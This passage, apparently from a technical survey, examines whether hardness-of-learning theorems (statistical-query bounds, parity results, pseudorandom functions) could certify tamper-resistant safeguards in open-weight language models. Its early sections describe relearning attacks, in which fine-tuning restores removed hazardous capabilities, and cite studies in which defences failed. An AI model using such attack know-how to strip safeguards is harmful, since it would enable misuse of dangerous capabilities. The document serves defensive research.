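# Computational hardness of learning as a basis for tamper-resistant neural networks

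## What a hardness-based guarantee would have to prove

A safeguard in a released AI model is tamper-resistant if it is hard to undo for someone who can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Computational learning theory studies how much data and computation it takes to learn a function from examples. Some of its theorems show that whole families of learning algorithms cannot feasibly learn certain functions, however well someone tunes them. For a hardness-based guarantee, the developer would have to make retraining a dangerous skill into a released model at least as hard as one of those learning problems. Whether this can work depends on what the guarantee would have to state and how far the known theorems fall short of it.

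### Open weights and relearning attacks

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot undo such a release. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Developers also add filters that screen questions and answers, but a user who runs the weights on a private machine can leave the filters out, so any protection that survives release has to be in the weights.

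Those weights came from gradient descent, and anyone who holds them can run more of it. The trainer picks some examples and a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts them. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

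The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and most trainers use variants that rescale the update, but the loop is the same. Fine-tuning runs this loop on an already trained model.

A relearning attack is further training of a released model to restore a capability that its developer removed or never taught. The concern is with hazardous capabilities, which are skills or knowledge that could help cause serious harm, such as weapons-related biology. A developer may filter such material out of the original training data or train the finished model to lose the capability, which is called unlearning. The attacker gathers relevant texts or question-answer pairs and trains the model on them until it answers well. These data need not be the material the developer removed. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability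 Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) accounts for this by framing the defender's problem as whether clean data that arrive after release can give the model a designated capability while preserving its normal usefulness.

Hardness of learning can only help block capabilities that the released weights lack. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still contain the answer. If it does, an attacker only has to train away the refusal, and hardness of learning offers no protection because there is little left to learn.

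### From experiments to proofs

The evidence for existing safeguards is experimental. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained against simulated attacks resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, in tests with up to 26 attacks. Such results cover only the attacks that were tried. Casper and colleagues observe that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred steps. Part of that gap may come from the difference in units, since 10,000 examples make about 310 steps at 32 examples a step. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) changed only the length of the attack. It tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more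 harmful than at release. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a search procedure to tune nine attacks and found at least one that worked well on each of 21 models. Both studies mostly measured willingness to comply with harmful requests, so they apply to removed knowledge only by analogy. But Zloczower and colleagues describe an order of moves that holds generally: the defender commits before release, and the attacker chooses an attack after looking at the weights. According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), no existing method of resisting such training came with a theoretical guarantee.

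Encryption also faces adversaries who choose their attacks after the scheme is fixed. In addition to evidence from failed attacks, cryptographers supply a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a stated mathematical problem. The proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But as Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) note in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, such proofs are only as good as their assumptions, and the assumption that the stated problem is hard is generally unproven. Confidence in it comes from years of people trying and failing to solve the problem. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should rest on surviving that scrutiny rather than on an absence of attacks.

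Reviewers can tell which systems a new attack affects when the hard problem behind each system is stated. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic shared new results on lattice problems, which underlie much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, described a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices that would take far more resources than is practical at today's key sizes. It reported that Anthropic had found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either sort. A safeguard whose support is 26 failed attacks has no stated problem that reviewers could check in this way.

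### What it means for a function to be hard to learn

The standard model is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". It starts from a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, for example all the functions that networks of a certain shape can compute. One member $f$ is the target, and the learner does not know which. An input distribution $D$, a rule for drawing inputs at random, supplies inputs $x$, and the learner sees pairs $(x, f(x))$. Its job is to output a predictor $h$ that satisfies

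$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples, whichever $f$ in the class is the target. An efficient learner does this in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. A hardness theorem states that no learner of some specified kind can.

Needing many examples and needing much computation are different obstacles, and hardness-based protection relies on the second. For a finite class, any predictor from $\mathcal{F}$ that fits

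$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

random examples perfectly will do. Now let $\mathcal{F}$ be a family of pseudorandom functions, keyed functions that no feasible computation can tell from random ones without the key. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each output is a single bit. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ the formula gives about 9,300 examples, a small file. The file holds enough information to settle the answer, but trying the keys one by one means up to $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, trials, and if the family is secure there is no feasible shortcut. An attacker with such a target could own all the data anyone could want and still get nowhere.

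To protect a network, a hardness theorem would have to cover every efficient predictor a learner could output. Some theorems cover only learners that must output a predictor from the class $\mathcal{F}$ itself, but an attacker can use any kind of network that gives the dangerous answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives an example of each type. For DNF formulas (logical ORs of ANDs), hardness under the restriction to $\mathcal{F}$ did not stop a learner that was free to output something else. For intersections of halfspaces (regions bounded by several linear inequalities), the hardness covers every efficient predictor, assuming that a certain lattice problem is hard.

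The input distribution matters as much. If a theorem leaves $D$ open, its proof may use a contrived distribution that resembles no real data. Earlier work had shown in this way that networks with a single hidden layer are hard to learn, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) proved that these networks remain hard to learn when the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, under a lattice assumption. This required a new theorem, and the distribution of biology textbooks would require another.

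### Recovery time and certificates

PAC learning has no released model in it. For that part, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, supply the definitions. An attack $A$ is a full recipe: which weights to train, with which optimiser and step sizes, and how to sample the data. Its recovery time (they call it a hitting time) is the number of training steps before the expected loss on the attacker's task falls to a stated level $\epsilon$:

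$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

If the loss never gets there, the recovery time is infinite. A certificate for a family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$ is a proved lower bound $B$ that holds for every attack in it:

$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A).$$

The fastest attack limits what a certificate can guarantee. If ninety-nine attacks need 5,000 steps and one needs 25, no valid certificate can exceed 25 steps. In one paired run on BERT-Tiny, a small language model, Rosati and colleagues multiplied some of the attention weights by a constant and divided others by it. This left every output unchanged but reduced the steps needed to recover an unlearned skill from 280 to 25. Their definition starts counting after any such preparation, so a certificate about total compute has to account for the preparation separately.

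Under this definition, no amount of testing can provide a guarantee. A test that recovers the capability in 300 steps proves that the infimum is at most 300, but a test that fails to recover it is evidence about only one attack and gives no lower bound for the rest of the family.

### The wanted theorem

A developer about to publish weights would like to be able to say: for these weights, this source of attack data, this family of attackers and this budget, the capability stays below a stated threshold. In symbols, let $\theta$ be the released weights, $S$ the data that the attacker draws from a source $P$, and $\mathfrak{A}_T$ the attacks in the family that cost at most $T$. Write $C$ for a score of the hazardous capability, $c$ for the threshold, and $U$ for a score of ordinary usefulness with a floor $u$. The theorem would state that $U(\theta) \ge u$ and that

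$$\text{for every } A \in \mathfrak{A}_T: \quad \Pr\big[\,C(A(\theta, S)) \ge c\,\big] \le \delta,$$

where the probability runs over the developer's random choices in making $\theta$, the draw of the data and the attack's own randomness. The usefulness condition keeps out a trivial solution. As Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer who overwrites a model with noise gets strong tamper resistance and a worthless model.

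The budget $T$ can be set too low or too high. A bound that sounds large may take little compute to reach. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). For a model with 8 billion weights and 8,192 tokens a step, 10,000 steps take about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A data-centre chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish them in under three hours, so a certificate of 10,000 steps would guarantee no more delay than that against an attacker with one such chip. $T$ also has an upper limit, because an attacker can always discard the release and train a new model. For this reason, Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker uses much less compute than the original training did.

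Hardness theorems are also usually asymptotic. They describe how the required computation grows as some size parameter $n$ goes to infinity, while the developer needs a figure for one particular model. In the lattice results of November 2026, for example, the new quantum attack greatly changed the growth rate but did not make it feasible to break the keys in use today. Cryptographers can at least say what $n$ is, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for knowledge of virology.

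### Where known theorems may fail to match

A known hardness theorem can fall short of this guarantee by covering different attackers than the guarantee requires, making a different function hard to learn, or assuming that the attacker starts from different weights.

An attacker who holds the weights can use any algorithm, so a lower bound on gradient methods leaves an opening unless no other method works better. Some lower bounds need no unproved assumption but apply only to restricted learners, such as those that use statistical queries, which return averages over the data to within a small error. Others cover every polynomial-time algorithm but depend on a cryptographic assumption. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) uses such an assumption to extend hardness for one family of functions from restricted learners to all polynomial-time algorithms. The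 attacker also chooses the data. In PAC learning, the learner receives inputs with final answers, but real training sets often include worked steps as well. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that these steps can reveal enough about the target to make a hard problem easy.

The function to be learned poses a deeper difficulty. The same paper notes that cryptography yields hard learning problems directly, whereas learning theorists want to know whether *natural* problems are hard. The usual proof shows that a class of functions contains a cryptographic function, so an algorithm that could learn the whole class would break the cryptography. The class therefore has hard members, but the proof does not show that any particular member is hard. Neural networks can express pseudorandom functions, but they can also express French grammar, which they learn well. Showing that a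 hazardous capability belongs to a hard class would thus not prove that the capability is hard to learn.

A pseudorandom function is hard to learn because its key is drawn at random after the attacker's algorithm is fixed, so an algorithm with one key written into it fails on nearly all the others. Dangerous knowledge such as virology has no secret key, because the facts are the same for everyone. A program that simply prints the weights of a finished dangerous model would meet the attacker's goal in zero steps, so the guarantee is false for any family of attack algorithms that includes it. The family has to exclude such programs by an explicit rule, for instance by limiting the attacker to training on data from $P$.

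An attacker has the starting weights $\theta$ as well as the examples $S$, while a learner in the PAC model has only $S$. This difference hardly matters if the target depends on a random key that played no part in making $\theta$. A learner starting from nothing could then produce weights like $\theta$ for itself and run the attack on them, and its total computation would be the original training plus the attack. If the theorem rules out learning with that much computation, it rules out the attack as well.

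Real capabilities lack this independence. Rosati and colleagues point out that even when a model is statistically independent of the particular harmful documents its developer filtered out, safe data and pretrained features can still support the harmful task. If a model is released without virology, an attacker still starts with its knowledge of cell biology and chemistry and its ability to read a paper.

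## Unconditional proofs: statistical queries and parities

Statistical-query lower bounds need no unproved assumption because they cover only learners that use averages over the data rather than individual examples. Gradient descent nearly fits this description, so the proofs are relevant to relearning attacks. The standard hard case is the parity function, which depends on whether the number of ones among a chosen set of input bits is odd or even. The labels are known to come from some parity, and the learner has to find the set. An algorithm that uses individual examples can find it easily by solving linear equations, so the difficulty comes entirely from the restriction to averages.

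### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, introduced the statistical query (SQ) model while looking for learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. The learner has no access to examples. It submits a function $q(x, y)$ of an input and its label, with values between $-1$ and $1$, together with a tolerance $t$. If $f$ is the target, an oracle may return any number $v$ that satisfies

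$$\big|\,v - \mathbb{E}_x[q(x, f(x))]\,\big| \le t.$$

For instance, a learner might query how often the third bit is one and the label is odd. The oracle may return any value within the tolerance, including the one that helps the learner least, so the error need not be random. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, with tolerances no smaller than one over a polynomial.

Anyone with ordinary examples can imitate the oracle by averaging $q$ over a sample. This takes on the order of $1/t^2$ examples per query, as Reyzin (2020) explains in the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. A tolerance of $10^{-3}$ takes about a million examples, and $10^{-6}$ takes about $10^{12}$. Kearns found that averages were enough for practically every class that researchers then knew how to learn efficiently in the PAC model, with the notable exception of parities.

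A gradient averaged over the data is a bundle of such queries. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the network's output and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The slope of the average loss along weight $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_j}\,\ell\big(p_\theta(x), f(x)\big)\right].$$

The trainer knows $\theta$, so the expression in brackets depends only on the example and its label. After rescaling to the range from $-1$ to $1$, its average can be estimated with one statistical query. Training a network with $P$ weights therefore takes $P$ queries per step, or $PT$ for a run of $T$ steps. *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2015) develops this simulation for convex problems, where approximating the gradient reduces to estimating the mean of a vector. According to *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs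 for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (2019), the simulation covers a broad class of convex methods, including gradient descent but not stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using individual examples or small batches.

The argument requires some noise in the gradient, because an exact average can reveal a single label. Suppose $q$ equals 1 when $x$ is one particular input and its label is odd, and 0 otherwise. Over uniformly random $n$-bit inputs, the average is $2^{-n}$ if that input's label is odd and 0 if it is even. If the input's only 1 is in position $i$, its label is odd exactly when position $i$ belongs to the hidden set, so $n$ such queries recover the whole set. For $n = 100$, the tolerance must be below $2^{-101}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994), in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning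 Using Fourier Analysis*, point out that zero tolerance would let a learner look up labels this way, so no such lower bound could hold.

### The parity bound, step by step

It helps to write each one in the input as $-1$ and each zero as $+1$. If $K$ is the hidden set of positions, the label is a product,

$$\chi_K(x) = \prod_{i \in K} x_i,$$

which is $-1$ when the number of ones in $K$ is odd. There are $2^n$ possible sets, and the inputs are uniform over all $2^n$ strings.

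Two different parities $\chi_K$ and $\chi_J$ are uncorrelated, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[\chi_K \chi_J] = 0$. Their product is the parity over the positions that belong to exactly one of $K$ and $J$. Flipping one of those positions reverses the product's sign, so the inputs form pairs on which the product cancels. The two parities therefore agree on exactly half of all inputs.

Now take an arbitrary query $q$. Since the label $y$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, the query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that the label multiplies:

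$$q(x,y) = a(x) + y\,b(x), \qquad a(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(q(x,1) + q(x,-1)\big), \quad b(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(q(x,1) - q(x,-1)\big).$$

Taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}[q(x, \chi_K(x))] = \mathbb{E}[a(x)] + \mathbb{E}[b(x)\chi_K(x)].$$

The first term is the same for every $K$, and the learner could compute it without labels. Only the second term depends on the hidden set. It is the Fourier coefficient of $b$ at $K$, written $\hat b(K)$. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the argument for queries that are correlations with the label and notes that general queries need not have that form. The split into two terms, which Reyzin credits to Bshouty and Feldman, extends the argument to general queries whenever the input distribution is fixed.

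These coefficients cannot all be large. Functions on $2^n$ inputs form a space of $2^n$ dimensions, and the $2^n$ parities are perpendicular axes for it. Pythagoras's theorem, which in this setting has the name Parseval's identity, then gives

$$\sum_K \hat b(K)^2 = \mathbb{E}[b(x)^2] \le 1.$$

If $r$ of the coefficients are larger than $t$ in absolute value, their squares add up to more than $rt^2$, so $r$ must be less than $1/t^2$.

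Suppose the oracle returns $\mathbb{E}[a(x)]$ every time, as if the coefficient were zero. This is a legal answer for every parity whose coefficient is at most $t$ in size, so each query rules out fewer than $1/t^2$ parities. After $Q$ queries, more than $2^n - Q/t^2$ of them are still possible. If even two remain, the learner can fail, because they disagree on half of all inputs and any predictor must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs for one of them. A learner that guarantees a lower error than that needs

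$$Q > (2^n - 1)\,t^2.$$

Choosing later queries based on earlier answers does not help, because the learner could have computed those answers itself. The proof also allows the learner unlimited computation between queries. It depends only on the information in the answers, so it would hold even if every cryptographic assumption were false.

Kearns's original proof used an averaged form of the same fact. For queries with values 0 and 1, the variance of the correct answer over a random choice of parity is at most $1/2^{n+2}$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean, almost every parity is consistent with the same uninformative answers, so most sets are hard to learn. If $K$ is random, the chance that these answers to $Q$ queries rule out the true set is below $Q/(t^2 2^n)$. With 100 bits, a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and a billion queries, that chance is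 less than one in a billion.

### What the bound gives in numbers

For $n = 100$ there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ parities. At a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, a query can rule out at most $10^{12}$ of them, so the learner needs about $10^{18}$ queries. Dividing this by the number of queries per step gives a lower bound on the recovery time. Computing a gradient for a network with 8 billion weights takes 8 billion queries, so recovery takes at least about 160 million steps. With a million weights, it takes at least about $10^{12}$ steps. This counting argument therefore gives a weaker guarantee for a larger network, even though the hidden function is the same.

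The parity is often known to be sparse, meaning that the hidden set is small. If the set has $k$ positions, $\binom{n}{k}$ replaces $2^n$. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that SQ algorithms cannot do much better on sparse parities than trying every set of size $k$. When $k$ is small, though, trying every set takes little computation. The table applies the bound to 100-bit inputs.

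| Size of hidden set | Candidate sets | Queries needed at $t = 10^{-3}$ | Queries needed at $t = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | no useful bound | no useful bound |
| 10 | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{7}$ | 17 |
| 20 | $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{14}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{8}$ |
| Any | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ |

With three hidden positions and a tolerance of $10^{-3}$, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.16 queries, which rules out nothing. A learner could query the correlation of the labels with each of the 161,700 candidates. The right candidate has correlation 1 and the others have 0, so even a tolerance of 0.4 would be enough to identify it.

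The bound for ten hidden positions falls to 17 queries at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, but each answer then requires more examples. Making the tolerance ten times finer divides the required number of queries by 100 and multiplies the examples needed for each answer by 100. A learner that draws a fresh sample for every query therefore needs a total number of examples close to the number of candidate sets, whatever tolerance it chooses. This count does not apply to a learner that reuses one sample for many queries.

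### SQ dimension

The parity proof used the fact that there are very many parities and no two are correlated. Blum and colleagues turned this property into a measure of difficulty for any class of functions. The SQ dimension of a class, under a given input distribution, is the largest $d$ for which the class contains $d$ functions with almost no correlation between any two. Their definition allows a correlation of at most $1/d^3$, while Reyzin's survey allows $1/d$. The class of all parities on $n$ bits has SQ dimension $2^n$.

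In the survey's version, a learner whose tolerances are at least $t$ needs at least

$$\frac{d\,t^2 - 1}{2}$$

queries. Reyzin gives a short proof, due to Szörényi, for queries that are correlations. Let $A$ be the functions in the family whose correlation with $b$ is at least $t$. The sum of these functions then has a correlation with $b$ of at least $|A|t$. But nearly uncorrelated functions partly cancel when added, and the length of their sum is at most $\sqrt{|A| + |A|^2/d}$. Since $b$ has length at most 1, $|A|t$ cannot exceed that figure, which gives $|A| \le d/(dt^2 - 1)$. The same limit applies to functions with a correlation of $-t$ or below. Each query therefore rules out at most $2d/(dt^2-1)$ functions, and dividing $d$ by this number gives the bound.

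A small SQ dimension makes a class at least slightly learnable. Blum and colleagues take a largest possible family of $d$ nearly uncorrelated functions from the class and query the target's correlation with each. At least one correlation must be noticeable, because otherwise we could add the target to the family, which is already as large as possible. The function with that correlation predicts the target a little better than a coin toss, but this argument does not guarantee high accuracy.

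The measure also shows that familiar classes are hard to learn. A decision tree with 1,024 leaves can compute any parity of 10 bits by branching on each bit in turn. If the input has 1,024 bits, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ such parities, all uncorrelated, so no efficient SQ algorithm learns every tree of that size. People still routinely fit decision trees to data, because the trees that describe real data seldom compute parities.

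To apply this kind of proof to a hazardous capability, a developer would have to show that the capability could equally well have been any of a huge family of tasks that are almost uncorrelated with one another. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, doubt that ordinary image and sound tasks meet this condition. They point out that the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network probably already has some correlation with that pixel's colour, and training can build on it. Parities give training no such initial correlation to build on, because a function that gets all but one of the hidden positions right is still uncorrelated with the label.

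### Gradients that barely depend on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, applied the same reasoning to the gradient as a whole. They fixed the network's weights $\theta$, drew the target $h$ at random from a family $\mathcal{H}$ of uncorrelated functions, and measured how much the gradient changes with the target. Write $L_h$ for the average loss when $h$ supplies the labels, and let $G(\theta)^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared length of the output's gradient, $\partial p_\theta(x)/\partial\theta$. Then

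$$\mathbb{E}_h \big\| \nabla L_h(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{h'} \nabla L_{h'}(\theta) \big\|^2 \le \frac{G(\theta)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}.$$

With the squared loss $\tfrac12 (p_\theta(x) - h(x))^2$, it is easy to see why. The gradient is

$$\nabla L_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[p_\theta(x) \frac{\partial p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[h(x) \frac{\partial p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right],$$

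and only the second term involves the target. For each weight, that term is the correlation of $h$ with one fixed function. The squares of these correlations, added over all the members of $\mathcal{H}$, cannot exceed the average square of that fixed function. Adding over the weights gives at most $G(\theta)^2$, and averaging over the targets divides this by $|\mathcal{H}|$. The theorem also covers classification losses that depend on the product of output and label, as long as they change no faster than that product does.

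For parities on 100 bits, $|\mathcal{H}| = 2^{100}$. Even if $G(\theta)$ is as large as $10^5$, the gradient for a typical parity differs from the average over all parities by only about $10^{-10}$, so it is almost the same whichever set of bits is hidden. This holds for any differentiable network, and making the network deeper or wider does not help unless $G(\theta)$ becomes enormous. Proving that training fails also requires assuming a small error in each gradient, though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this error can be far smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

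They also trained networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer with ten times as many units as input bits, wide enough to compute any of the parities exactly. Accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The general query bound is much weaker at that size. With a tolerance of 0.1, roughly what an average over 100 examples provides, the bound for 30 bits is about 10 million queries. Training a network of this shape, with about 9,600 weights, uses that many queries in 1,100 steps, so the query count alone could not explain a failure that lasts much longer.

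One objection to the SQ model is that its oracle may choose the worst possible error, whereas real noise is not chosen to hinder training. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) answers this objection with a theorem about random noise. The theorem covers gradient descent that averages over all inputs and adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight at every step. When this method trains a network of polynomial size on a random parity, it fails to reach an accuracy of even $1/2 + 2^{-n/10}$ in fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps. The noise needs a variance of only $2^{-n/10}$, and the learning rate and the size of the derivatives may go up to $2^{n/10}$. The result holds for any initial weights that do not depend on the hidden set, once $n$ is large enough. At 1,000 bits the limit would be $2^{100}$ steps, but at 100 bits the same formula gives 1,024.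 The result depends on the averaging as well as the noise, since the same paper shows that some specially built networks learn parities by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time.

### Why the bounds concern a class

For a given learner, the SQ bound guarantees that most parities are hard, but no single parity is hard for every learner, because a learner may have that parity built in. A parity of $k$ bits depends only on how many of them are ones, so a network with one hidden layer of $k+1$ units can compute it exactly. Someone who knows the hidden set can choose the weights by hand, without training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the random choice of the set. They note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the input one bit at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

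Yet ordinary networks also fail on parities that are fixed and known. In their 2018 paper, Abbe and Sandon generated images by colouring each square of a 13-by-13 grid black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 such images. It labelled the training images correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. This parity always covers all 169 squares, so a theorem about randomly chosen sets does not directly explain the result.

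Symmetry closes part of this gap. If the initial weights are independent random draws from one distribution, all input positions are equivalent before training. The parity of the first half of the squares is then as hard to learn, on average over initial weights, as the parity of any other set of that size. So if training fails on random sets of that size, it also fails on each particular one. But this argument requires very many sets of the same size, so it does not cover the parity in Abbe and Sandon's experiment, which uses the only set that contains all 169 squares.

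A hazardous capability is also a fixed target, so a hardness theorem for a single fixed function would suit it better, provided that the theorem excludes attackers who already know that function.

### A theorem for fixed parities

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved such a theorem for every sufficiently large parity, including the parity of all the bits. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units:

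$$N_\theta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j \,\big[w_j \cdot x + b_j\big]_+, \qquad [z]_+ = \max(z, 0).$$

Training adjusts all the weights $u_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$. The loss is the negative correlation between the output and the parity, averaged over every possible input:

$$F_K(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_x[N_\theta(x)\,\chi_K(x)].$$

A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0, and one that computes the parity exactly has a loss of $-1$. The initial weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Each step follows the exact average gradient and then adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_i$ of the same variance:

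$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta \nabla F_K(\theta_i) - \xi_i.$$

Let $k$ be the number of positions in $K$ and $T$ the number of steps. The theorem requires at least 30 input bits and

$$k \ge 72 \max\big\{\ln(6mn\sigma),\; \ln(5mn\sigma^2(T+1))\big\}.$$

It then guarantees that

$$|F_K(\theta_T)| < e^{-k/18} \quad \text{with probability at least} \quad 1 - \left(\frac{\eta\sqrt{T}}{2\sigma} + T + 2\right)e^{-k/18}.$$

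For a network with 2,001 hidden units trained on the parity of all 2,000 input bits for a million steps, with $\sigma = \eta = 0.01$, the condition requires $k$ to be at least about 1,540, which 2,000 satisfies. The probability that the loss moves even $10^{-48}$ away from zero is then below $10^{-42}$. For 100 bits, the same theorem guarantees almost nothing. The guaranteed probability drops to zero before 260 steps, and with the 101 hidden units used in the exact construction, $\sigma$ has to be below about $7 \times 10^{-5}$. In practice, networks already struggle at 30 bits, so the constants probably reflect the method of proof more than the true difficulty.

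The proof depends on how strongly a single hidden unit correlates with a parity. Leaving aside a few factors, the gradient for the unit's weights $w_j$ is the correlation between the parity and a threshold function that is 1 when $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Shoshani and Shamir show that, for Gaussian $w$ and no offset $b$, the average square of this correlation is less than $6e^{-k/4}$, which is under $10^{-10}$ at $k = 100$. This average is taken over random weights, so the target parity can stay fixed.

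Some choices of weights have larger gradients. If all the entries of $w$ are equal, the threshold function is a majority vote, whose correlation with the parity of all the bits can be as large as about $1/\sqrt{k}$. The proof must show that training is unlikely to reach such weights. Shoshani and Shamir compare the real run with an altered one that treats every gradient shorter than $e^{-k/18}$ as zero. The noise makes the two runs almost indistinguishable. The altered run is a random walk until it enters a region with large gradients, and a random walk of this length rarely enters one. It also hardly ever ends at a network that has learned anything.

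This is why the theorem needs Gaussian initialization and Gaussian noise, which keep the weights spread evenly in all directions. An attacker who retrains a released model starts from weights shaped by earlier training, which may lie in one of the exceptional regions. The choice of units also matters. Shoshani and Shamir cite a result by Abbe and Boix-Adsera in which the same kind of noisy training makes measurable progress on parities when the units have a bump-shaped response and the initial weights are whole numbers.

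The correlation loss is also less common in practice than the squared loss. Shoshani and Shamir prove hardness under the squared loss only for a network with a single unit. One unit cannot compute a parity, but for even $k$ of at least 4, well-chosen weights reduce the loss from 1 to at most $1 - 1/(8k^2)$. Noisy gradient descent fails to achieve even this small reduction, and its loss stays exponentially close to 1, unless the number of steps or another training setting is exponentially large in $k$. Their proof does not extend to a full hidden layer with the squared loss, or to stochastic gradient descent, whose noise depends on the current weights and varies by direction. They conjecture that parities are hard to learn for an extremely broad class of networks under both kinds of training, but leave open which networks belong to it.

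## Proofs that rest on cryptography

The statistical-query bounds do not cover attackers who use individual examples, for instance to solve linear equations. A reduction from a cryptographic problem covers every efficient algorithm, but it relies on an unproved assumption. One such assumption is that secure pseudorandom functions exist, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

### Pseudorandom functions

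Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali defined pseudorandom functions (PRFs) in the 1980s by means of a test. Let $F_k$ be a function that anyone with the $n$-bit key $k$ can compute quickly, with one bit of output. An algorithm $D$ may ask for the value of an unknown function at any inputs it likes. The function is either $F_k$, for a random key, or a truly random function $R$, whose value at each input is a separate coin toss. At the end, $D$ outputs 1 or 0. The family is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time $D$ satisfies

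$$\big|\Pr[D^{F_k} = 1] - \Pr[D^{R} = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.

They also showed how to build such a family from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches $n$ random bits into $2n$ bits that look random. The construction applies the generator to the key, then keeps the left half of the output if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It repeats this on the kept half with each remaining input bit. A 128-bit input takes 128 rounds and leads to one of $2^{128}$ endpoints, whose first bit can serve as the label. Later work built generators from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert, so PRFs don't require special algebraic structure.

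Now suppose that a learner sees $m$ labelled examples at random $n$-bit inputs and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, outputs a predictor $h$ with error at most $\varepsilon$. This learner gives us a distinguisher:

1. Ask for the unknown function's value at $m$ random inputs.
2. Run the learner on the answers to get $h$.
3. Pick one more random input, and output 1 if $h$ predicts the function's value there correctly.

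If the function is $F_k$, the prediction is right with probability at least $(1-\delta)(1-\varepsilon)$. If it is $R$, the value at a new input is a coin toss that nothing in the training data could reveal, so the prediction is right half the time. The only exception is an input that already appeared in the training data, which has a chance of at most $m/2^n$. The gap between the two cases is therefore at least

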